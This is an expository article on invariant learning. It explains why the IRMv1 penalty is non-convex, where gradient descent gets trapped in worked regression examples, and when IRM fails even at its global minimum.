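# Invariant Learning: Non-Convex Bilevel Objectives and Their Convex Alternatives

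## The problem of learning from several environments

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning that uses data from several sources, such as hospitals, countries, years or experimental set-ups, to find a predictor that keeps working when conditions change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known method, usually called IRM. Can any algorithm guarantee that it will find such a predictor when one exists? Ordinary regression has a guarantee of that kind, but IRM does not. A method can miss the right predictor in more than one way.

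### Environments, risk and spurious features

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach. If the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other, the link between background and label varies by country, but the link between the animal's shape and the label does not. Invariant learning uses that difference, which the common practice of shuffling all the data together discards.

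An *environment*, called a *domain* in some papers, is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of features X and label Y. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e, written R_e(f), is its average loss there. For regression the loss is squared error, so R_e(f) = E_e[(Y − f(X))²], where E_e means the average over environment e. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) pools the data from all environments and fits the one predictor with the lowest average loss. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) distinguishes the empirical risk, an average over a finite sample, from the expected risk, an average over the true distribution. With unlimited data the two coincide.

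A *spurious feature*, such as the background colour, is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out that if background and animal still agree more than half the time in a new environment, a predictor that uses the background may well do better there than one that ignores it. Invariance protects against environments where relying on the background would do badly. Arjovsky and colleagues want to keep the highest risk small over all environments that could arise, including ones nobody has sampled.

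### The IRM problem

We can split a predictor f into two stages, f = w∘Φ, where the representation Φ turns the raw features into new ones and the final layer w turns those into a prediction. An *invariant predictor* is built on a representation for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. For squared error, this means that the average label among examples with a given value of Φ(X) is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

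IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk. With training environments 1 to m, the problem is:

minimise over Φ and w:  R_1(w∘Φ) + … + R_m(w∘Φ)

subject to:  w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all final layers w̄, for every e from 1 to m.

The total risk in the top line is needed because a representation can be invariant and still be useless for prediction. A representation that maps every input to zero satisfies the constraints, since every linear final layer then does equally well in every environment, but it predicts nothing. The constraints enforce invariance, but they are hard to handle because each one is itself an optimisation problem. This makes IRM a *bilevel problem*, in which checking whether a candidate Φ is allowed requires solving m inner minimisations. In practice, people train IRMv1, a single-level version that replaces the constraints with a penalty.

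### Two small regressions

For a linear predictor f(x) = vᵀx, the squared-error risk depends on the features only through two sets of averages. These are the second-moment matrix Σ_e = E_e[XXᵀ] and the vector of cross-moments with the label, u_e = E_e[XY]. Expanding the square gives

R_e(v) = vᵀΣ_e v − 2vᵀu_e + E_e[Y²].

The gradient is 2(Σ_e v − u_e), and setting it to zero gives the linear system Σ_e v = u_e. When the environments are equally large, ERM solves the same system with Σ_e and u_e replaced by their averages over the environments.

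**Example A** is the regression that Arjovsky and colleagues use to open their argument. X1 has mean zero and variance s, the label is Y = X1 + noise of variance s, and X2 = Y + noise of variance 1. So X1 causes Y, which causes X2. The two environments have s = 10 and s = 20.

The moments follow directly. E[X1²] = s and E[X1X2] = s. Y has variance 2s, so E[X2²] = 2s + 1, E[X1Y] = s and E[X2Y] = 2s. The system to solve is

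s·v1 + s·v2 = s

s·v1 + (2s + 1)·v2 = 2s.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (s + 1)·v2 = s, so v2 = s/(s + 1) and v1 = 1/(s + 1). Every moment is linear in s, so pooling the two environments is equivalent to setting s = 15. ERM then gives (1/16, 15/16), or about (0.06, 0.94), which puts nearly all the weight on the effect.

**Example B** keeps the label noise fixed and changes the features' own variation instead. In both environments, Y = X1 + noise of variance 1, and X2 = Y + its own noise. The variance of X1 rises from 1 in the first environment to 2 in the second, and the variance of X2's noise rises from 1 to 3. The same calculation gives the lower half of the table, where semicolons separate matrix rows.

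| Data | Σ_e | u_e | Least-squares solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, s = 10 | [10, 10; 10, 21] | (10, 20) | (1/11, 10/11) |
| A, s = 20 | [20, 20; 20, 41] | (20, 40) | (1/21, 20/21) |
| A, pooled | [15, 15; 15, 31] | (15, 30) | (1/16, 15/16) |
| B, first | [1, 1; 1, 3] | (1, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| B, second | [2, 2; 2, 6] | (2, 3) | (3/4, 1/4) |
| B, pooled | [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 4.5] | (1.5, 2.5) | (2/3, 1/3) |

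In both examples the invariant predictor is (1, 0), which gives X1 weight one and X2 weight zero. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in all four environments. Regressing Y on X2 alone gives coefficients of 20/21 and 40/41 in Example A, and 2/3 and 1/2 in Example B.

In Example A, the invariant predictor (1, 0) has training risks of 10 and 20, against roughly 0.92 and 0.96 for the pooled solution. But in an environment that Arjovsky and colleagues imagine, where X2 is fixed at one million, the pooled predictor is off by more than 900,000, while (1, 0) predicts as well as before. The gap in training risk is smaller in Example B, where the invariant predictor has risks of 1 and 1 and the pooled one has 5/9 and 7/9. The errors of (1, 0) have the same variance in both environments of Example B, but not in Example A. Some of IRM's rivals look for errors that match across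 environments, so they could work on Example B, but their assumption is false in Example A.

Neither reweighting the environments nor minimising the worst training risk instead of the average helps. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution to the worst-case problem is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the environment risks. In Example A, every such weighting acts like a value of s between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 is at least 10/11. In Example B, it is at least 1/4.

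Does the IRM problem itself return (1, 0)? If v is an invariant linear predictor, its final layer is optimal in each environment, so rescaling v by a factor slightly off 1 cannot lower any R_e. The derivative with respect to that factor must vanish, which means vᵀΣ_e v = vᵀu_e for every e. In Example A this condition reads

s(v1² + 2v1v2 + 2v2² − v1 − 2v2) + v2² = 0

at both s = 10 and s = 20. The bracket must then be zero, so v2 = 0, and what remains is v1² = v1. Exactly two linear predictors survive, (0, 0) and (1, 0). Their total risks are 60 and 30, and IRM picks (1, 0). Example B has the same two survivors, with totals of 5 and 2. So the right answer is there to find, but the set of allowed predictors consists of two isolated points, with nothing allowed on the line between them. Gradient descent, which moves in small steps, has no path through a set like that.

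### What a guarantee rests on

A *stationary point* of a function is a point where its gradient is zero, which can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point. At a *local minimum*, the function's value is no higher than at any nearby point, and at a *global minimum*, it is no higher than at any other point. A *global convergence guarantee* is a theorem stating that a given algorithm reaches the global minimum from any starting point.

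Such theorems mostly come from convexity. A function g is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph: g(αx + (1 − α)y) ≤ αg(x) + (1 − α)g(y) for every α between 0 and 1. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, and *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) gives the short proof. Suppose x is a local minimum and y is any other point. A small enough step from x towards y cannot lower g. By convexity, the value of g after that step is at most a weighted average of g(x) and g(y). If g(y) were lower than g(x), that average would also be lower than g(x), and the step would lower g, which contradicts x being a local minimum.

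Least squares is the model case. Its risk is a convex quadratic, because vᵀΣ_e v is the average of a square and so never negative, and solving one linear system gives the global minimum without a starting point. A solution like this, which comes from linear equations or eigenvectors with no iterative search, is called a *closed form*. Convex problems in general have no closed form, but Boyd and Vandenberghe's convex optimisation textbook describes methods that solve them reliably and, in some cases, provably within a number of operations polynomial in the problem's size. For smooth non-convex problems, they warn that the starting point is critical and that a local solution comes with little indication of how far it is from the best one.

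For a smooth non-convex loss, the usual theory guarantees much less. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard result that if the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the starting loss is at most Δ above the lowest possible value, gradient descent finds a point with gradient norm at most ε within 2LΔ/ε² steps. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but a small gradient by itself is no evidence of a low loss. If we assume only this smoothness, the number of evaluations needed to find a loss within ε of the global minimum grows at least like (1/ε)^d in the worst case, where d is the number of parameters. For ten parameters and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion evaluations, up to constants.

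Weissmann proves that once gradient descent comes close enough to an isolated local minimum, it stays nearby and converges to it, provided the steps are bounded and the loss keeps falling. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent from a random start has probability one of avoiding saddles that have a direction of downward curvature, but it can still get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Training can still succeed when the loss is non-convex. Carmon and colleagues mention problems, such as matrix completion, where researchers have shown that the stationary points gradient methods reach are global minima or close to it. But no general theorem guarantees this without convexity, so each loss has to be studied individually. The degree of the loss gives a rough idea of what to expect. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, note that the stationary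 points of a quadratic polynomial can be found by solving a linear system, while for degree four and above it is strongly NP-hard even to decide whether a local minimum exists. (NP-hard means that no fast algorithm exists for all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.) The IRMv1 penalty has degree four for linear regression, but the hardness result concerns the worst case over all quartics, so it does not settle whether this particular penalty is hard to minimize.

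Xiao and Chen (2024), in *Unlocking Global Optimality in Bilevel Optimization*, report that most algorithms for bilevel problems guarantee only stationary points or local optima, and that finding the global optimum is NP-hard in general. The combined problem can have local minima that are not global even when neither level does on its own. In one of their examples, the outer loss is ½(u − 2 sin v)², whose stationary points are all global minima, and the inner problem picks v to minimise ½(u − v)², which is convex. The inner solution is v = u. Substituting it gives ½(u − 2 sin u)², which has a global minimum of zero but also a local minimum of about 15.7 near u = 7.33. Gradient descent with small steps from u = 8 converges to this local minimum. Xiao and Chen also give a case where both levels are convex but the combined problem is not.

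### Three ways to miss the right predictor

A method can fail because its global minimiser is the wrong predictor, because it has too little data, or because nobody can compute the minimiser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, includes both too few environments and a poorly solved non-convex problem in its list of ways invariant objectives fail. These failures need different remedies, since more data will not fix an optimiser that stops at the wrong point, and even a perfect solver will return the wrong predictor if that predictor minimises the objective.

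Whether the global minimiser is right depends on the objective and the environments. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that an exact solution of a bilevel problem very close to the one above minimises the worst-case risk. Their main condition, which is strong, is that whatever is invariant across the training environments must be invariant across all environments. They assume the problem can be solved exactly and explicitly leave aside how to solve it. Kamath and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the simplified version of IRM can fail even with representative environments, because it counts some predictors as invariant that are not.

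The amount of data includes both the number of examples and the number of environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja et al., 2020) compares how many examples IRM and ERM need. Environments are often scarcer than examples. A hospital network, for instance, can collect data from more patients far more easily than it can acquire more hospitals. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) shows that, for linear classification, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of features that vary with the environment.

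Examples A and B rule out both of these concerns for IRM. Its global minimiser is (1, 0), two environments are enough to identify it uniquely, and the moments are exact. If training still ends somewhere else, either the optimiser has failed to find the minimiser or the original objective has been changed.

The remaining problem is computation, where the evidence is the least encouraging. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier estimator, by Fan and colleagues, that needs about as much data as ordinary regression. This result holds only for the global minimiser of a non-convex objective, and the algorithm that finds it takes time exponential in the number of features. A later variant trained by gradient descent does well in practice but has no guarantee. Gu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even for linear models with two environments.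 *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (October 2026) keeps the combinatorial choice of features and uses solvers for problems that are convex apart from some integer variables. One set of its simulations uses 20 features.

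## The IRMv1 penalty: why it is non-convex and where training gets stuck

*RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, calls IRMv1 the most widely adopted implementation of IRM and lists "optimization challenges" as its drawback. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) cites five later groups of researchers who built methods on the same penalty. If the penalty's shape makes it hard to optimize, many methods share that problem.

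Arjovsky and colleagues derive IRMv1 from the bilevel problem in several steps. Each step removes a numerical difficulty, but the problem remains non-convex throughout.

### From constraints to a penalty

The first step moves the constraints into the loss. Instead of requiring the final layer w to be optimal in every environment, Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

R_1(w∘Φ) + … + R_m(w∘Φ) + λ·[D(w, Φ, 1) + … + D(w, Φ, m)].

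Here D(w, Φ, e) measures how far w is from optimal in environment e. The *penalty strength* λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of invariance relative to risk. Gradient descent requires D to be differentiable in both Φ and w.

With a linear final layer and squared error there is an obvious candidate. For a fixed representation, the best final layer in environment e is the least-squares solution

w_e = E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]⁻¹ E_e[Φ(X)Y],

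so D could simply be the squared distance between w and w_e. This turns out to be a terrible choice, and Example A shows why. Take the representation that keeps X1 and multiplies X2 by a number c, and fix w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is X1 whatever c is. At c = 0 the second feature is gone, (1, 0) is a best final layer, and the distance is zero. Now let c be tiny but not zero. Least squares still puts a weight of s/(s + 1) on X2, and since the representation has shrunk X2, the final layer must divide by c to make up for it. The best final layer is (1/(s + 1), s/((s + 1)c)), and its squared distance from w is

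(s/(s + 1))²·(1 + 1/c²).

With s = 10, the penalty is about 8,300 at c = 0.01 and grows without limit as c shrinks, but at exactly c = 0 it drops to zero. Descent from any other value of c moves away from the right representation, c = 0, because the penalty falls as c grows. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the penalty as approaching zero for large c. With s = 10 it levels off at 0.83 instead, but descent still leads away from c = 0. They report that even severe regularisation of the inner least-squares problem does not fix this.

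The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so the next step gets rid of it. The least-squares solution is whatever satisfies the normal equations, E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w = E_e[Φ(X)Y]. Rather than solving these equations and measuring a distance to the solution, one can measure how badly w violates them:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w − E_e[Φ(X)Y]‖².

This is zero exactly when w is optimal. It is a polynomial in Φ and w, so it has no jumps. For the same representation as before, the first normal equation holds and the second has a residual of cs, which gives D = c²s². The total over the two environments of Example A is 500c², a parabola with its minimum at c = 0.

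The parabola makes the penalty look simpler than it is, though, because only one number varies. When all of Φ can vary, the second-moment matrix in the formula is quadratic in Φ, and squaring makes D quartic. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the penalty is non-convex for general Φ.

### Why the final layer can stay at 1

The normal-equation penalty can fall without the predictor becoming any more invariant. Multiplying Φ by γ and dividing w by γ leaves the predictor and its risk unchanged, but it multiplies the violation of the normal equations by γ and the penalty by γ². With γ = 0.1, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. An optimiser could therefore drive the penalty towards zero just by rescaling Φ and w.

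The remedy is to fix w and train only Φ. Applying an invertible change of features to Φ and its inverse to w leaves the predictor unchanged, so an invariant predictor can be written with any non-zero final layer. One such layer is (1, 0, …, 0), which uses only the first output of Φ. This raises the question of whether a representation with a single output is enough.

For linear predictors it is. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes that each risk R_e is convex and differentiable. A vector v can then be written as v = Φᵀw, where Φ is a matrix and w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment at once, if and only if

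vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e.

The matrices Φ that allow this are the ones whose null space is orthogonal to v and contains all the gradients ∇R_e(v).

To prove this, suppose first that w is optimal on top of Φ in environment e. Then the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero, so Φ∇R_e(v) = 0, and multiplying by wᵀ gives vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, and let Φ be the single row vᵀ with w = 1. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is then vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0, so w = 1 is optimal because the risk is convex. Every linear invariant predictor can therefore be rewritten with a one-output representation and a final layer of 1, however many outputs its original representation has.

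*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves a similar lemma without requiring Φ to be linear. For squared or logistic loss, using a single number as the final layer yields the same set of invariant predictors as using linear final layers of any dimension. That set contains every truly invariant predictor, but it can also contain the false ones mentioned earlier.

With w fixed at 1, Φ is the entire predictor, and the normal-equation penalty is, up to a constant, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w. This gives IRMv1:

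minimise over Φ the sum over e of R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)².

In this form the penalty also makes sense for other convex losses, such as cross-entropy, and for a neural network Φ. For training on small random batches, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the derivatives from two independent batches, which estimates the squared derivative without bias. (Squaring the derivative from one batch would add its sampling variance.)

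The penalty tests only for a zero derivative, which implies optimality only if the risk is convex in the final layer. The risk is convex for linear final layers, but Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), points out that convexity generally fails for non-linear ones. Also, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* notes that the penalised problem is equivalent to the constrained one only at λ = ∞. At any finite λ, the minimiser trades some invariance for lower risk.

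### Ellipsoids that meet at zero

For linear regression the penalty has an explicit formula. Scaling the predictor v by w gives the risk

R_e(wv) = w²·vᵀΣ_e v − 2w·vᵀu_e + E_e[Y²].

Its derivative at w = 1 is 2(vᵀΣ_e v − vᵀu_e), so the penalty in environment e is

4(vᵀΣ_e v − vᵀu_e)².

The expression in brackets is quadratic in v, so the penalty is quartic in v. It is zero where vᵀΣ_e v = vᵀu_e, the same condition that made (0, 0) and (1, 0) the only invariant predictors in Examples A and B.

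Completing the square shows what this zero set looks like. Write v_e for the least-squares solution in environment e. The condition becomes

(v − v_e/2)ᵀ Σ_e (v − v_e/2) = ¼·v_eᵀΣ_e v_e,

which is an ellipsoid (an ellipse, if there are two features) with its centre at v_e/2. The zero predictor and the least-squares solution sit at opposite ends of a diameter. So within a single environment, the penalty is zero both for a predictor that ignores all the features and for one that exploits every correlation it can. Invariant predictors lie where the ellipsoids of all the environments meet. Since every ellipsoid passes through v = 0, that is always one of the meeting points.

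A convex function that is never negative must be zero on the whole line segment between any two of its zeros. The IRMv1 penalty is never negative, and its zeros form the surface of an ellipsoid, but a segment between two of them passes through the interior, where the penalty is positive. The penalty is therefore non-convex even with a single environment, when there are no other environments to be invariant across.

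Arjovsky and colleagues describe the same geometry. They write that the intersection of the ellipsoids consists of several disconnected pieces, one of which contains v = 0, and so the problem "remains nonconvex, and therefore sensitive to initialization". This is true even of the linear problem with the final layer already fixed, which is about the simplest case of IRM. They also note that each environment's condition removes about one dimension from the space of predictors, so with d weights and m environments the pieces have dimension d − m or more. With two weights and two environments, as in Examples A and B, the pieces are isolated points.

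### One feature is enough to cause trouble

To see how the non-convexity affects training, take the smallest regression there is. It has one feature with unit variance and unit covariance with the label, so Σ = 1 and u = 1. The risk is (v − 1)² plus a constant, the penalty is 4(v² − v)² = 4v²(v − 1)², and the IRMv1 objective comes to

(v − 1)²(1 + 4λv²) + constant.

There is no spurious feature here, and adding more environments with the same moments would only multiply the objective by a constant. The right answer is v = 1, which is the least-squares solution, is invariant, and is the global minimum for every λ.

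The derivative of the objective is

2(v − 1)(8λv² − 4λv + 1).

For λ below 2 the quadratic factor has no real roots, so v = 1 is the only stationary point. (The objective is convex only up to λ = ½, but between ½ and 2 the lack of convexity does no harm.) For λ above 2, two more stationary points appear, at

v = ¼(1 ± √(1 − 2/λ)).

The one with the plus sign is a local maximum. The one with the minus sign is a local minimum, and a bad one.

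At λ = 100 the bad minimum is at v = 0.0025, where the objective, excluding the constant, is about 1. The objective rises to about 25 at v = 0.497, then falls to zero at v = 1. Gradient descent with small steps therefore converges to 0.0025 from any start below 0.497, including zero and all negative values. The resulting model's predictions are close to zero, even though ordinary regression solves this problem with a single division.

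Larger steps don't get gradient descent over the barrier. The curvature at v = 1 is 8λ + 2, or 802, so descent can't converge there with a step size above roughly 0.0025. The slope at v = 0 is −2, so even the largest usable step size moves v by only about 0.005, a hundredth of the distance to the top of the barrier.

The λ at which a bad minimum appears depends on the label's units. If the feature has variance σ² and the true coefficient is β, substituting v = βt gives the same landscape in t with λβ²σ² in place of λ. Here β²σ² is the part of the label's variance that the feature explains. Recording the label in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000, so a λ that was harmless in metres can produce a bad minimum.

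The values of λ used in practice are well above 2. The sample code in Arjovsky and colleagues' appendix minimises the penalty plus 10⁻⁵ times the risk, which is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000.

### Two zeros in each example

The penalty in Example A is zero at (0, 0) and (1, 0). At their midpoint, the bracket vᵀΣ_e v − vᵀu_e equals s/4 − s/2 = −s/4, which is −2.5 in one environment and −5 in the other, so the total penalty is 4(6.25 + 25) = 125.

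Example B has the same two zeros. Its conditions are

v1² + 2v1v2 + 3v2² − v1 − 2v2 = 0

2v1² + 4v1v2 + 6v2² − 2v1 − 3v2 = 0.

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives v2 = 0, which leaves v1² = v1, so v1 is either 0 or 1. At the midpoint between these two solutions, the brackets are −¼ and −½, and the total penalty is 1.25.

The following argument shows that for large λ, every path between the zeros crosses a region of high penalty. A high penalty on the straight line alone does not prove that descent gets stuck, because with two features a curved path might avoid it.

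Let R be the total risk, P the total penalty, and z an isolated zero of P. Some closed ball around z contains no other zero. P is continuous and positive on the ball's surface, so it has a minimum p > 0 there. Squared error is never negative, so the objective R + λP is at least λp on the surface. At z the objective is R(z). Once λ exceeds R(z)/p, the objective is lower at z than anywhere on the surface, so its minimum over the ball lies strictly inside and is a local minimum. Descent that starts at z with small enough steps never leaves the ball, because each step lowers the objective and leaving would mean crossing the surface, where the objective is higher than at z.

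The ball can be arbitrarily small if λ is large enough, so the local minimum moves towards z as λ grows. Both examples have an isolated zero at (0, 0), so both have a trap near the zero predictor for every large enough λ. Training commonly starts with small weights, and therefore near zero.

With more weights than environments, the zeros of the penalty usually form surfaces, so the origin is not isolated. The argument still applies to a whole piece of the zero set if that piece is bounded and separate from the rest. Descent can move along the piece to its lowest-risk point but can't cross to another piece, so training can still get trapped if the origin and the right predictor are on different pieces.

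### Where the minima lie

The global minimiser, by contrast, approaches the correct solution as λ grows. In Example A the objective at (1, 0) is 30 for every λ, because the penalty there is zero. The global minimiser's objective can be no higher, so its risk is at most 30 and its penalty at most 30/λ. As λ grows the penalty must go to zero, which leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 0) as possible limits. The risk at (0, 0) is 60, which is above the bound of 30, so the global minimiser tends to (1, 0). The same argument works in Example B, with risks of 2 and 5. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University and from MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* prove the general theorem that global minimisers of a penalised problem approach a solution of the constrained one. The theorem assumes we have the global minimiser at each λ, but IRMv1 training is not guaranteed to find it.

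Solving for the stationary points numerically gives these positions:

| Data | λ | Global minimum | Bad local minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | (0.74, 0.46) | (−0.64, 0.45) |
| A | 10,000 | (0.98, 0.12) | (−0.11, 0.06) and (0.15, −0.07) |
| A | 1,000,000 | (1.00, 0.03) | (−0.012, 0.006) and (0.013, −0.006) |
| B | 100 | (0.99, 0.02) | (−0.003, 0.003) |

Example B behaves much like the one-feature case. At λ = 100, the objective is 5 at the origin and above 5.1 everywhere on a circle of radius 0.1 around it. Small-step descent from zero weights therefore stays inside that circle and never reaches the global minimum, where the objective is below 2.

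In Example A, the two conditions have the form sQ(v) + v2² = 0 with the same quadratic Q, so the ellipse for s = 10 lies inside the ellipse for s = 20 and touches it at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The penalty is low in a narrow valley between the two curves, and descent can travel a long way along it. A bad minimum first appears in this valley, near (−0.93, 1.01), when λ passes about 21, and it moves towards the origin as λ grows. Until λ reaches about 3,800, it is the only bad minimum, and a run that starts close to the origin may descend to it or to the global minimum, depending on which side it starts from. Beyond 3,800, a second bad minimum blocks the other side too.

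The touching ellipses also make the global minimum approach (1, 0) slowly as λ grows. If we move a small distance t along the valley away from (1, 0), the risk falls in proportion to t, but the penalty rises only like t⁴. The two balance where t is proportional to λ^(−1/3), so λ must be a thousand times larger to cut the leftover weight on X2 by a factor of ten. Even with perfect optimisation, that weight is 0.12 at λ = 10,000, and the predictor would be off by about 115,000 in the environment where X2 is fixed at one million. In Example B the ellipses cross at an angle, so the penalty rises like t² and the leftover weight shrinks in proportion to 1/λ.

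Raising λ therefore brings the global minimum closer to the invariant predictor, but it also creates the traps and closes off the ways around them.

### Where gradient descent ends up

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, ran gradient descent on a problem very close to these two. It has two environments, one invariant feature and one spurious feature, and the features and the label are angles. The invariant feature matches the label with probability 0.75 and is otherwise random, while the spurious one matches it with probability 1 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. Here the two ellipses meet at four points. Calculated from the moments of the set-up, these are (0, 0), the invariant predictor (0.75, 0), and two predictors that use the spurious feature, (0.67, 0.24) and (0.67, −0.24). One of the last two has a lower training risk than the invariant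 predictor, so the invariant predictor is not the global minimum. With a penalty weight of 50,000 and the full data set at every step, the end point of gradient descent also depended heavily on the starting point, and most runs missed the invariant predictor.

Huh and Baidya also trained neural networks on images. IRMv1 often drove the network to output zero for every input. In their main results table, its risk is 1.00 on the regression task, in both training and test, and 0.69 on all three classification tasks. 0.69 is ln 2, the logistic loss of a model that always outputs zero. The collapse happened even when they turned the penalty on only late in training. Results were much better when they imposed the same constraints with a different algorithm, the augmented Lagrangian method, so the constraints alone can't explain the collapse.

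*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) points out that the IRMv1 penalty is non-convex even for linear models, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach an invariant predictor. Non-convexity alone only removes the usual proof that gradient descent always finds the global minimum. The local minima in Examples A and B rule out any such theorem for small-step descent at a large fixed λ. A guarantee for well-chosen starting points, or for a λ that changes during training, remains possible in principle, but proving one looks hard. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) studies the related question of which of many perfect classifiers a training algorithm finds, and notes that existing techniques do not apply to non-convex losses such as the IRMv1 penalty. It instead gives a result about the minimisers of a regularised problem, which leaves open what training reaches.

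*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves, for a model of classification, that the best invariant predictor is a stationary point of the constrained problem. The paper calls this result misleading, because many useless predictors are also stationary points. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the best invariant predictor.

None of this means that IRMv1 always fails. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, including three of IRM's original authors, tested IRMv1 on a larger variant of Example A with five causes, five effects and three environments. They ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser on the full data, picked the best of 20 random settings by validation error, and repeated the procedure 50 times. For comparison, they trained an oracle, an ordinary regression on data with the spurious features shuffled.

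| Environment | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Second | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 |
| Third | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 |

These are mean squared errors on test data where the spurious features carry no information. IRMv1 closes most of the gap between ERM and the oracle in all three environments, so training does not always end near the zero predictor. On the two classification problems in the same default comparison, IRMv1 does no better than ERM.

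The starting point may explain part of the difference between good and bad results. In the sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues, there are two causes and two effects, and the correct weights are (1, 1, 0, 0). Training starts from (1, 1, 1, 1), so the weights on the causes are already right and the optimiser only has to reduce the other two to zero. This starting point is also far from the origin, where training can get stuck.

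In *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) used four variants of the same kind of regression and drew the true weights at random on two different scales. IRMv1 beat ERM in all four variants on the larger scale, where many of the true weights were close to 1, but lost to ERM in all four on the smaller scale. ERM trained by stochastic gradient descent matched the exact least-squares solution on both scales, so the data were not hard to fit. Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that local minima under a badly tuned λ may be involved, though they doubt that optimisation explains the whole effect. Smaller true weights also reduce the variance that the causes explain, which in the one-feature landscape has the same effect as lowering λ. A weaker effective penalty would move the global minimum itself towards the ERM solution, so the experiment doesn't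 show whether IRMv1 lost because training got stuck in a local minimum or because the global minimum moved.

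## Cases where IRM fails even at its global minimum

In Examples A and B, the global minimum of IRMv1 approaches the right predictor as λ grows, but training can stop at a bad local minimum. On other data, the global minimum itself uses spurious features, so even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong predictor.

### Two-bit environments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the training data, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, and in the test data the link between colour and label reverses. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues reduce this problem to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1, which stands for the digit, is a copy of Y with its sign flipped with probability α. X2, which stands for the colour, is a copy of Y with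 its sign flipped with probability β_e. Only β_e changes between environments, so X1 is invariant and X2 is spurious.

Write a = 1 − 2α and b_e = 1 − 2β_e for the correlations of X1 and X2 with the label. Both features have second moment 1, and their cross-moment is ab_e. The IRMv1 penalty is then zero when

v1² + v2² + 2ab_e·v1v2 = a·v1 + b_e·v2.

Subtracting this condition in one environment from the same condition in another leaves 2a·v1v2 = v2. If v2 = 0, the solutions are the zero predictor and the right answer, (a, 0). But v1 = 1/(2a) also works, and then the condition gives

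v2 = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

These two extra solutions exist whenever a² is above ½, which means α is below 0.146 or above 0.854. With a = 0.75, the same formula gives the two false predictors in Huh and Baidya's angle problem.

Kamath and colleagues set α = 0.1, with β = 0.2 and 0.25 in training and β = 0.9 at test time. "Linear IRM" below means IRM with a linear final layer, the limit of IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity. The losses are half the squared error.

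| Predictor | Weights | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.69, 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | (0.80, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | (0.63, 0.33) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero predictor | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM puts more weight on the spurious feature than ERM does, and its test loss is higher. (The first three predictors always have the same sign as X1, so they make the same yes-or-no decisions. What suffers is the confidence attached to them.)

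Kamath and colleagues listed the stationary points of the IRMv1 objective and picked the one with the lowest value, so the failure isn't due to the optimiser. As λ grows, the minimiser moves smoothly from the ERM solution to the false predictor and relies more on X2. Adding environments doesn't help, because the derivative inside the penalty is linear in β_e, so a predictor with zero penalty at two values of β_e has zero penalty at all of them. Linear IRM selects the false predictor as long as the average β_e in training is below about 0.29.

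The original Colored MNIST problem, the best-known demonstration of IRM, has a noise level of α = 0.25. The extra solutions don't exist at that level, so this failure cannot occur. Linear IRM finds the right predictor and has a loss of 0.375 at β = 0.9, against 0.985 for ERM.

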